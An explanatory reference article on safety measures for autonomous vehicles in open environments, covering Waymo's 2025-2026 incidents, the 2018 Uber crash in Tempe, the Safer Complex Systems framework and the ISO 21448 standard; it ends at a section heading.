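# Safety measures before release and during operation for autonomous systems in open environments

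## Measures before release, measures in operation and the open context

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without continuous human control, such as a driverless taxi or a delivery drone. To make it safe, engineers analyse hazards, write specifications, run tests and sometimes prove properties mathematically before release. Once the machine is in use, a monitor inside it can trigger a stop, the company that runs it can send out corrections, and a regulator can restrict its permit. Safety engineers call these two groups design-time and operation-time measures. The distinction matters most for machines that work in surroundings nobody can describe completely in advance, and public roads are the standard example.

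On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had planned for dark signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally request confirmation before they proceed. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests spiked, creating a backlog, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

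City officials later questioned Waymo at a hearing. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that about 70 remote staff are on hand at any time for the whole fleet, and that there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, according to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

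The accounts differ on the cause. CBS News reports that the cellular network failed and cut the cars off from their base, while Waymo mentions only the backlog. On either account, Waymo had specified what a car should do at one dark intersection, and the procedure had worked in smaller outages, but the company had evidently not determined how it would perform if a third of a city lost power at once.

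### When a measure acts

A design-time measure is one whose effect engineers settle before release, such as a hazard analysis, a design change, a test campaign or a proof. Waymo's decision to specify that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops is an example. An operation-time measure acts while the system is in use, whether inside the machine, at its operator or at a regulator. Examples are the request for confirmation, the pause in service that Waymo ordered at 6 p.m. that evening, and the update it began sending to the fleet afterwards, which gives the cars information about regional outages.

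*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a study of how to assure and regulate automated driving, describes measures at design time as removing or limiting the causes of complexity in a system, and with them the uncertainty about how it will behave. Measures in operation then reduce the effect of the remaining uncertainty.

Runtime monitors are hard to classify as design-time or operation-time measures. A runtime monitor is a component that checks the system or its surroundings during use and can start a response, for instance by slowing a car when its camera image degrades. Engineers design and test it before release, but it counts as an operation-time measure because its protective effect depends on something it detects in use. The tests that show the monitor works are design-time measures. The distinction is partly a convention, since the four-way-stop rule also runs as software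 on the road, but that rule is part of the driving function, whereas a monitor checks the driving function or the assumptions behind it. Software updates also involve both kinds of measure. An operator decides on an update because of something that happened in use, which makes it an operation-time measure, but the operator then has to take design-time measures by analysing and testing the new version before releasing it.

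Operation-time measures also differ greatly in speed. The following sorting, by speed and place, is this reference's own.

Safety measures in the machine act within fractions of a second to minutes. They can respond fast enough but too weakly, as in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came upon a flooded lane in extreme weather. The software recognised the hazard and slowed the car but still let it drive into the water, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*.

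Operators take hours to months to put measures in place. After the incident in San Antonio, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and changed the vehicles' maps as a stopgap, then filed a recall covering 3,791 vehicles while it developed a lasting remedy.

Regulators usually take months to years to introduce a measure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) opened public comment on new rules for autonomous vehicles on 25 April 2025, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It then revised the text twice and adopted it on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The blackout happened partway through this process. Under the new rules, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area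 within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

These times are typical, but a regulator with the right power can act much faster. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding up traffic. The California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban came quickly partly because of similar earlier incidents, which had led Waymo to pause freeway rides in May and recall nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction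 zone incidents*. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after those corrections, so the regulator's slower measure was making up for the company's quicker one, which had not worked.

Burton and McDermid also use three levels: technical and human factors, management and operations, and regulation and governance. They divide the levels by who is responsible, and each level also includes design-time measures. The levels come from a framework that the same researchers earlier applied to the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

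### Why the road is an open context

The patrol vehicles on 6 November were carrying out a traffic break, in which a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to give crews time to clear debris or an accident ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by the first one he met but slowing down anyway, because he judged that he should not try to pass a weaving police car. The ordinary rules about signs, lanes and speed limits do not cover this situation, so drivers work out for themselves what to do. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, regard transferring such decisions to a machine that lacks human understanding of context as the most fundamental challenge in assuring autonomous systems.

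An open context is an operating environment that nobody can fully specify at design time, because it is too complex or because it changes. A driverless railway such as London's Docklands Light Railway is the opposite case. McDermid and colleagues note that barriers control human access to its tracks, that a signalling system controls train movements, and that railways of this type have good safety records. The Docklands railway's builders kept out most of what they would otherwise have had to specify. A city cannot close off its streets in this way. Many settings, such as factories and fenced mines, fall between these two cases.

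Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, argue that a complex system in an open context can never be "perfectly valid", meaning free of all risk. They start from the premise that a developer has to get the system's purpose, its context and its realization (the machine as built) right together, but that nobody can describe any of them completely.

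- People can usually say what a car ought to do in a given situation once they see it. They cannot list the situations beforehand, so the written purpose stays abstract and leaves room for different readings.
- The facts about the context that matter depend on the machine. Metal structures by the road matter to a car with radar, and heat radiation may not matter at all unless the car carries a sensor that reacts to it.
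- The interplay of a machine's components produces behaviour that nobody can easily read off the components one by one.

Developers therefore work from a model. Poddey and colleagues write $\bar{T}$ for purpose, context and machine as the developers expect them to be, $T^{\dagger}$ for what these turn out to be in reality, and $\tilde{T}$ for the combinations that carry no risk. Since nobody can draw the boundary of $\tilde{T}$, they settle for a system without unreasonable risk. In simplified form the goal is

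$$\bar{T} \approx T^{\dagger} \quad \text{and} \quad T^{\dagger} \in \{\tilde{T} + \text{loss}\}$$

where "loss" stands for harm below the level that society refuses to accept. The model has to match reality well enough, reality has to fall among the acceptable cases, and both have to stay true under stress. Developers can check neither condition directly, because they only ever reason from $\bar{T}$.

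Testing alone does not make up for gaps in the developers' model of the environment, since they usually derive the tests from the same model. If they never thought of traffic breaks, their test plan probably omits them too. Clean test results then look like evidence of safety, even though a car can match its specification exactly and still be dangerous. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it much worse than having no evidence.

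They recommend that developers write down the assumptions behind each step of the design and keep checking them after release, using "assumption monitors". They also recommend constraints that keep the system away from states in which serious harm becomes possible, so that one false assumption does not lead directly to an accident. The paper calls all the work after release "ongoing validation". For the San Francisco blackout, the assumption might have been that requests for confirmation never arrive faster than staff can answer them, and a count of waiting requests would have served as its monitor.

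This argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it. It claims that an open context is infinitely complex, but the conclusion would also follow from a finite context that nobody could describe completely. The claim that the context changes after release supports the conclusion more strongly, because even a complete description would go out of date. Poddey and colleagues don't promise that monitoring catches everything. One of the cases they list is a system that is unsafe in a way that neither the tests nor any monitor can reveal, so the developers learn of it when the unacceptable loss happens.

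### What a claim of safety covers

Engineers respond to an open context partly by designing a system for only some of its conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. These specific conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD). Waymo narrowed its ODD when it tightened its weather limits after San Antonio.

A narrower ODD reduces surprises but does not eliminate them. The traffic break, for example, happened on a freeway where Waymo was offering rides. Conditions can also change during a trip. McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a system always stays within its intended domain, and their safety process has a separate phase for operation outside it.

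Inside the domain, either of two safety properties can fail. Functional safety, the subject of the automotive standard ISO 26262, is the absence of unreasonable risk from faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a circuit failure that makes a camera go blank. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or limits in performance. For example, a camera with no faults may still be unable to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun.

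Developers combine the evidence on measures before release and in operation in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The standard is acceptable safety because some risk, called residual risk, always remains after all the measures. A safety case can become invalid even if the system is unchanged, because the environment it describes may change. Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Safety, complexity and automated driving*, think it unrealistic to expect developers to reach an adequate level of safety before deployment that lasts for a vehicle's lifetime without further controls and updates.

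Burton and McDermid describe a British proposal, from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, in which one authority would approve the safety case before release and an in-use regulator would then compare what happens on the road with a target. They cite a target of $10^{-7}$ hazardous events per hour, or one in ten million hours. If a single manufacturer missed the target, the regulator would work with that manufacturer. If all manufacturers missed it equally, the regulator might conclude that the technical specifications were at fault and revise them.

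### Foreseen and unforeseen trouble

Burton and colleagues define robustness as a system's ability to cope with foreseen events, and resilience as its ability to absorb unforeseen ones. In their usage, a resilient system may change its behaviour, or even its purpose, as long as it continues to operate safely. The four-way-stop rule made Waymo's cars robust against a dark traffic signal, but the fleet was not resilient against the blackout until people at the company changed its purpose from carrying passengers to getting off the streets.

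Robustness corresponds only loosely to design-time measures, and resilience to operation-time ones. Burton and McDermid call for both qualities at design time. One objection is that if engineers can state the conditions under which a monitor should step in, they could have built the main system to handle those conditions. Burton and McDermid answer that the monitor must use a fundamentally different model from the main system, so that it can detect what the main system cannot. They doubt that this fully solves the problem for complex systems, because whoever builds the monitor must also make explicit what nobody has managed to specify.

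How much a monitor can do depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the physical world, such as the noise in a radar return. Engineers can measure it before release and allow a safety margin for it. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in knowledge that makes a model of the world inadequate, and more data or tests can narrow it. A car's software can sometimes detect epistemic uncertainty during operation, for example when a classifier gives a low score to every label it has for an object.

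Ontological uncertainty is ignorance that a system cannot detect because its model lacks a relevant part of the world. A car whose software has no category for a traffic break may classify the patrol vehicle, with high confidence, as a slow car to overtake. Burton and McDermid conclude that resolving this kind of uncertainty requires measures external to the system. What counts as external depends on where one sets the system's boundary. A separate monitor may be enough if it uses a different model; otherwise, the operator, the regulator or a bystander has to correct the error. On 6 November, highway patrol officers did so by holding the car back.

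## The Safer Complex Systems framework and the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

In the San Francisco blackout, dark traffic signals, a surge in requests and a limited remote staff combined to stall Waymo's cars. No single broken part in a car explains the stall. Safety engineers call this a systemic failure because it arises from how the parts of a system interact with each other and with their surroundings. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) proposed a framework for describing such failures and the measures against them. Engineering X, a programme of the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, commissioned the work, and the team based the framework's categories on accidents in aviation, healthcare, road transport, supply networks and other fields.

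Not every accident in a complicated machine is systemic. If a badly made brake seizes and a tyre bursts as an aircraft lands, the cause is a single faulty part. The team does consider the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes systemic, because the unsafe behaviour emerged from the aircraft and its pilots together.

### Six elements at three layers

The core of the framework is a chain from causes of complexity, through their consequences, to systemic failures. McDermid and colleagues compare it to an older chain in safety engineering, in which a component fault puts a system into an erroneous state and the error then leads to a failure. A cause might be rapid technological change. Its consequence, if nobody manages it, might be that regulations lag behind the technology. The systemic failure occurs when a regulator then lets an unsafe system into service. In the team's reading of an E. coli outbreak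 in Germany, standards had fallen behind, which made regulatory control inadequate, and infected beansprouts entered the food supply after passing the required tests.

The team calls design-time and operation-time measures controls. Design-time controls act early in this chain, and operation-time controls act late, when the consequences threaten to grow into a systemic failure or already have. The sixth element is exacerbating factors, which amplify the complexity or weaken the controls. One example is the lack of international coordination that forces Eurostar trains to carry Belgian, British and French signalling systems.

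Each element appears at three layers. The technical and task layer covers the machine and the people who operate or encounter it, including bystanders who never agreed to take part. The management layer covers the organisations that design, run and maintain the machine, and the governance layer covers laws, standards and regulators. At the technical and task layer, hazard analysis is a design-time control and rehearsing for emergencies is an operation-time control. A company applies an operation-time control at the management layer when it searches its operating data for early signs of danger, and a regulator applies one at the governance layer when it uses an accident in one system to correct others.

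McDermid and colleagues give operation-time controls more weight than traditional safety engineering does, because emergent behaviour has to be managed as it appears. They also point out that some systems have no overall designer. One example is the mix of automated cars, human drivers and ambulances on a city street. Operation-time controls are the only option for such a system as a whole, although engineers can still improve its parts.

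Burton and colleagues call this approach holistic, which mainly refers to where an analyst draws the boundary of the system. A carmaker might include the sensors, software and brakes. For automated driving, the researchers also include road infrastructure, other road users, emergency services, regulations and the responsible authorities, and they redraw the boundary if the analysis finds something relevant outside it. Holistic also means coordinating measures across the layers, since a failure at one layer may have its cause at another.

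### The crash, second by second

The researchers illustrate the framework with a crash on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona. The details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an automated driving system still under development. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead from left to right, where there was no crosswalk.

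The car's data show how its software classified the pedestrian. The first detection came from radar, and the later classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
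| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and travelling along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
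| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; no room to steer around it; software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal assigned to its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane was usually assigned the goal of continuing along that lane, while an unknown object had no goal and was treated as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or moving along the next lane.

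Classifying Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian would have helped Uber's software predict that she would cross the road, but not immediately. The software did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks, so it could predict a crossing only after tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian for a while.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency, which Uber's engineers had defined as a situation requiring deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or jerk (the rate of change of deceleration) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could act, but it did not alert her when that second began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow the car gradually. Uber told investigators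 that it had worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres.

The limits on braking mattered as well as the lost second. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. A rough calculation suggests that if the software had started to brake immediately, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the jerk limit made the deceleration build up so slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, and the same maximum deceleration, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph. The software needed to predict her path earlier to avoid her altogether.

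According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, but the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console where the phone was. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

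The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise one of two competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got broadly similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

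### Which measures were missing

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. Burton and colleagues, by contrast, treat both the software's weaknesses and the operator's inattention as emergent properties that arose at least partly from management and governance. They sort the failures by layer but do not sort the missing measures by when they act, so the last column of this table adds that timing.

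| What went wrong | Layer | Measure that was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Software dropped tracking history and had no goal of crossing for pedestrians away from crosswalks | Technical and task | Design-time: hazard analysis and specification |
| Software held back braking and would not brake hard just to soften a crash | Technical and task | Operation-time measure, weakened by a design decision |
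| Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Technical and task | Operation-time measure, removed by a design decision |
| Operator watched her phone | Technical and task | Operation-time measure that failed |
| Uber cut the crew from two people to one | Management | Operation-time measure removed |
| Supervisors rarely checked the cabin video | Management | Operation-time measure available but hardly used |
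| Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan | Management | Both kinds missing |
| Arizona asked for no application or safety review | Governance | Design-time: approval before testing |
| Arizona suspended testing eight days after the death | Governance | Operation-time measure that came too late |

The operator was a safety measure during operation. Uber expected her to monitor for hazards and to act as the fallback when one arose. The engineers' design-time decisions to delay braking for a second and switch off Volvo's system made sense only if she did this reliably.

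People are bad at supervising automated systems, and they get worse at it as the automation works better. Researchers call this effect automation complacency. *Automated driving and safety* (Burton, 2021) gives it as an example of complexity at the task layer and describes supervision as so unstimulating that the supervisor ultimately fails to react when something goes wrong. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. On her previous lap that night, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same section of road.

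The operator therefore needed supervision, and Uber had two ways to provide it. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to record unusual events. The NTSB points out that another person in the car could also spot hazards and remind the driver of her duties. Uber dropped the position after a new tablet made recording simpler, and doing so also allowed it to run more cars. Each car also had a camera facing the operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used the video to catch 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors usually looked at the video only after somebody had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

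Uber also failed to use what it had learned on the road. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, but the software's designers had not accounted for these pedestrians. Field monitoring, in which a company studies its systems in use for hazards it missed, is meant to catch such omissions.

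The governance layer had few safeguards. Arizona asked companies that tested without anyone in the car for a written statement of compliance, but had no process for checking it. Companies that tested with an operator on board did not have to submit a statement. Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application describing how a company would manage crashes and inattentive operators, and that experts review it before the state issues a permit. It also recommended that the federal regulator make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them continually.

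The wide system boundary includes the design of the road, where it reveals a hazard that an analysis confined to the car would probably have missed. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, next to signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

Uber changed measures of both kinds before it resumed testing in December 2018. Its engineers changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and stop suppressing emergency braking. They moved their radar to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. The company put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software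 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

### The red X over a closed lane

Burton and colleagues also applied the framework to automated lane keeping systems before their introduction, while Britain was consulting on them. These systems keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. On Britain's smart motorways, a red X above a lane tells drivers to move out of it. The regulations for lane-keeping systems did not cover such signs or require cars to be able to change lanes, so a compliant car could keep driving under a red X.

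The researchers expect problems beyond the one car. Liability would be unclear, and human drivers who saw an automated car pass the sign might react unpredictably. Cars from different manufacturers might also respond differently.

At design time, they propose refining the specification so that the cars can deal with the signs and behave consistently enough across manufacturers to operate safely together. They note that this may require supporting regulations. During operation, they propose letting the motorway's infrastructure coordinate the cars, for instance by making them all move the same way as they approach a closed lane. The infrastructure could also move cars apart to let an ambulance through.

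The second remedy partly depends on the first, because a car must be able to change lanes to follow an instruction to do so. It also creates a new hazard, since a security weakness in the connection could affect many cars at once. The researchers therefore call for another round of analysis once the connection is part of the design.

### What the framework can predict

Classifying an accident after the fact is a weak test of any framework. These categories are so broad that nearly every accident will fit somewhere, and connections are easy to draw in hindsight.

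The framework leaves room for judgment in classifying factors, as the researchers' own examples show. *Safer Complex Systems* uses the Tempe crash to illustrate the transfer of risk to the pedestrian. In the later analysis by Burton and colleagues, the corresponding entry at the management layer is the transfer of responsibility to an inadequately trained and supervised operator. Both readings are reasonable, though the NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the system as a factor. In a worked example on protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic, McDermid and colleagues list scientific uncertainty about transmission as a cause of complexity, but note that it could equally be an exacerbating factor.

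The Tempe crash is also a doubtful example of emergence. The researchers define a complex system as one with behaviour that nobody would predict from knowing its parts and how they interact. But Uber's staff knew about jaywalking, and psychologists had been studying automation complacency for decades. An ordinary hazard analysis of what happens if the operator looks away would probably have revealed the main problem. Complexity may explain why nobody at Uber connected these known risks.

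McDermid and colleagues claim only that the framework is descriptive, meaning that it helps people describe a system or an accident clearly. They hope to make it analytical, so that users can assess risk before a system operates, and eventually generative, so that tools based on it can produce parts of a safety case. They say researchers would first have to establish which controls work against which causes, add mathematical models, and define the types of systemic failure more finely. For example, they suggest dividing mismatches between a system's model and the world into missing information, outdated information, and disagreement with the models that other systems or operators use. Uber's missing goal for jaywalkers would count as missing information.

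There is little early evidence on whether the framework works. At two online workshops in September 2020, with 131 participants from 20 countries, attendees found it broadly helpful. This suggests that people can use it, but does not show that it helps them find more hazards. In 2021, Burton and colleagues wrote that work to validate it in healthcare and urban air mobility was still under way. Researchers could test it properly by having separate teams analyse the same system before release, some with the framework and some with an established method, and then comparing the hazards each team listed with the incidents that follow.

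The red X analysis comes closest to a prediction because it identifies a specific situation in which a compliant car would do the wrong thing. Someone could have found the same gap by reading the two sets of rules side by side. The framework gives an analyst a reason to make that comparison, which is somewhat useful, but it doesn't estimate how likely the failure is or how it ranks against others.

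### From description to obligations

Two of the researchers later used the framework to set out what developers and operators ought to do. Burton and McDermid state three principles for highly automated systems:

1. Analyse the causes of complexity and uncertainty at all three layers, estimate the resulting risk, and choose measures for both design and operation.
2. Argue that the design-time measures at every layer are effective. They have to make the system both robust and resilient.
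3. Argue that the operation-time measures at every layer are effective. They have to uncover hazardous conditions that the developers missed, improve the estimate of how many remain, and include procedures for changing the system, its safety argument and the way people operate it.

A company has to give reasons and evidence that a safety driver will work as a safety measure before it counts the risk as covered. Burton and McDermid list conditions for effective human override: the person must understand the system's limits and the consequences of acting, have information that does not come from the system itself, have enough time to judge, and be able to carry out the action. The operator in Tempe had independent information through the windscreen, but if she relied on the alarm, she had a fifth of a second to respond.

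The principles also apply to decisions about which systems to release. Burton and McDermid want regulators to consider how hard it is to describe a system's task completely. It is far easier to assure the safety of a system that reads speed-limit signs to warn a driver than of one that recognises pedestrians in a city. If no suitable standard exists and a developer cannot show an equivalent level of safety by other means, they consider prohibition an option.

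They recommend choosing in advance what to monitor at each layer during operation. A company might count how often human operators intervene, since a rise could mean conditions on the road have changed. If the assumptions in the safety case no longer hold, the company can run more tests, change the software or restrict where the cars drive. Regulators could collect some of these figures across whole fleets.

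It is hard to choose indicators that give warning before anyone is hurt. Burton and McDermid concede that people may identify some of them only by studying a system's behaviour afterwards. In Tempe, Uber could have identified the two most useful ones before the crash, because its operators were already encountering jaywalkers and its cameras were already recording where those operators looked.

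## ISO 21448: how the SOTIF standard leads to monitoring in operation

Uber's software in Tempe discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions by design, so replacing a defective part would not have prevented the crash. ISO 21448, titled *Road vehicles: Safety of the intended functionality*, covers dangers of this kind. It complements ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, which assumes that the intended function is safe and covers faults that make a car depart from it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) explains the gap with potholes. If nobody specified that a car should adapt its speed to a bad road surface, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned, and an ISO 26262 analysis produces no requirement about potholes.

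### From a road sign to a collision

ISO (2022) gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when a collision seems imminent. On a highway, the system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The sensors, computer and brakes can all be free of faults. The standard's definitions break the path to an accident into steps:

1. A triggering condition is a specific condition of the scenario that starts the sequence. Here it is whatever makes the sign look like a vehicle, perhaps its position just beyond a bend.
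2. The triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, in this case the limited accuracy of the perception software.
3. The software reports a vehicle that is not there. ISO calls such a wrong result from one component an output insufficiency.
4. The car brakes for no reason, which is the hazardous behaviour.
5. If another car is following closely, this becomes a hazardous event, because the braking can now lead to harm.
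6. If the driver behind cannot stop or steer away in time, harm follows.

The limited accuracy is a performance insufficiency. A functional insufficiency can also lie in the specification, for example if it omits an uncommon road sign. Uber's specification had such a gap, because it included no goal for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks.

The sequence can stop at any step. On an empty road, for example, braking for a sign harms nobody, so engineers have to estimate how often the triggering condition occurs and how often it occurs in situations where harm is possible. The condition may be more common in those situations. On an east-west road, commuters meet a low sun and dense traffic at the same hours, so multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would understate the risk. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios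 in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the standard requires developers to account for this dependence before they argue that low exposure means low risk.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, find the causal model too coarse for learned perception. A detector that misses an obstacle in a single camera frame rarely causes an accident, because the car can brake a little harder a moment later. If the detector keeps missing the obstacle as the car approaches, even full braking will come too late. A company that counted only single errors could therefore badly misjudge how often its cars are in danger. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose specifying hazardous patterns of errors over time, such as the total time for which an obstacle goes undetected during an approach.

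The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. Switching on a highway system in a town is direct misuse, which can itself be a triggering condition. Falling asleep while supervising the system is indirect misuse, which does not cause the hazardous behaviour but leaves nobody to correct it. ISO notes that accidents involving indirect misuse typically require two functional insufficiencies, one in the driving function and one in whatever should have detected the inattentive driver. The Tempe crash was similar, since the cabin camera recorded the operator looking at her phone but did not alert anyone.

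### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a study for the US road safety regulator, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied the 2019 version of the method to a generic highway pilot. The system is Level 3, which means that it drives and watches the road by itself while a user stays ready to take over on request. Even on a highway in good weather, well inside its ODD, it could meet glare that its front camera cannot handle. The examples in this table extend that case to a low sun.

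| Area | Developers know of it | Hazardous | Example | What developers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Overcast sky, clear lane markings | Confirm that the car copes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Low sun ahead washes out the lane markings | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
| 3 | No | Yes | Low sun on a wet road makes a sealed crack look like a lane marking | Search for such cases and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
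| 4 | No | No | An unusual pattern of shadows that the car handles correctly | Nothing; the process does not include a search for these |

When a test driver discovers the sealed crack, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. Once engineers fix the problem and show that the fix works, the scenario moves to area 1. Area 2 can therefore grow for a while even when safety work is going well. Reichenbächer and colleagues warn that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common scenario with severe consequences may therefore pose more risk than many rare ones.

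Engineers can work through a list of area 2 scenarios one by one, but they cannot do this for area 3. The experts interviewed by Becker and colleagues agreed that developers are unlikely ever to remove every scenario from area 3. The scenarios that remain contribute to the residual risk.

### From specification to release

Under clause 5, developers describe the function, its ODD, its driving policy and its design. Because cameras and radars have different weaknesses, developers must also name the sensors at this stage, which the corresponding step in ISO 26262 does not require. The pilot has a camera, a radar, satellite positioning and maps. Its ODD is highways in good weather, which includes clear mornings with the sun just above the road.

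Clause 6 covers what the vehicle might do wrong, whatever the cause. Becker and colleagues identified four hazards, one of which is leaving the lane or the road while the system is engaged. If a hazard cannot injure anyone, or if people can generally control it, the analysis can stop. Drifting into the next lane at highway speed meets neither condition, so the developers set an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is reasonable. The criterion might be one accident in a certain number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics.

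Under Clause 7, developers look for the causes, which are weaknesses in the sensors and algorithms and the conditions that activate them. Becker and colleagues found 59 potential triggering events of this kind (the 2019 term for triggering conditions) and another 22 related to misuse. The ten for the camera include light reflections and shadows, and markings with too little contrast against the pavement. In the example, the developers now know that a low sun can hide the lane markings, and they estimate whether the car's response is acceptable.

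If it is not, clause 8 covers the remedies. Developers could modify the system, for instance by fitting a camera that copes better with bright light. They could also restrict the function to keep it from operating on certain roads while the sun is low, or have the car hand control to the user. They then update the specification and return to clause 5, since each remedy can introduce problems of its own, such as a handover just as the sun dazzles the user as well as the camera. Becker and colleagues list 126 possible measures for their pilot, but they ran no tests or simulations, so their study does not show how well any of them work.

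Once the design looks acceptable on paper, clause 9 requires a strategy for verification and validation, including validation targets, which are values that developers use to argue that the system meets the acceptance criterion. A target might be a certain number of hours of endurance running without hazardous behaviour. Clause 10 covers the known scenarios. Engineers test sensing, planning and actuation separately and then the whole system, for example by driving towards the sun at different heights. Good average performance is not enough, because a lane detector that is excellent over a year could still be dangerous at sunrise. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of learned lidar detectors, states that the analysis has to establish under which conditions a performance target is met.

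Clause 11 requires developers to show with sufficient confidence that the residual risk from unknown scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. They can vary the parameters of simulated scenarios, systematically or at random, and they can drive long distances on real roads. These methods work best together, because developers might come across the sealed crack once, by luck, while driving and can then simulate hundreds of variations of it. Under clause 12, they review all the results, argue that the system is acceptably safe, and recommend for or against release.

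### Why the release decision rests on an estimate

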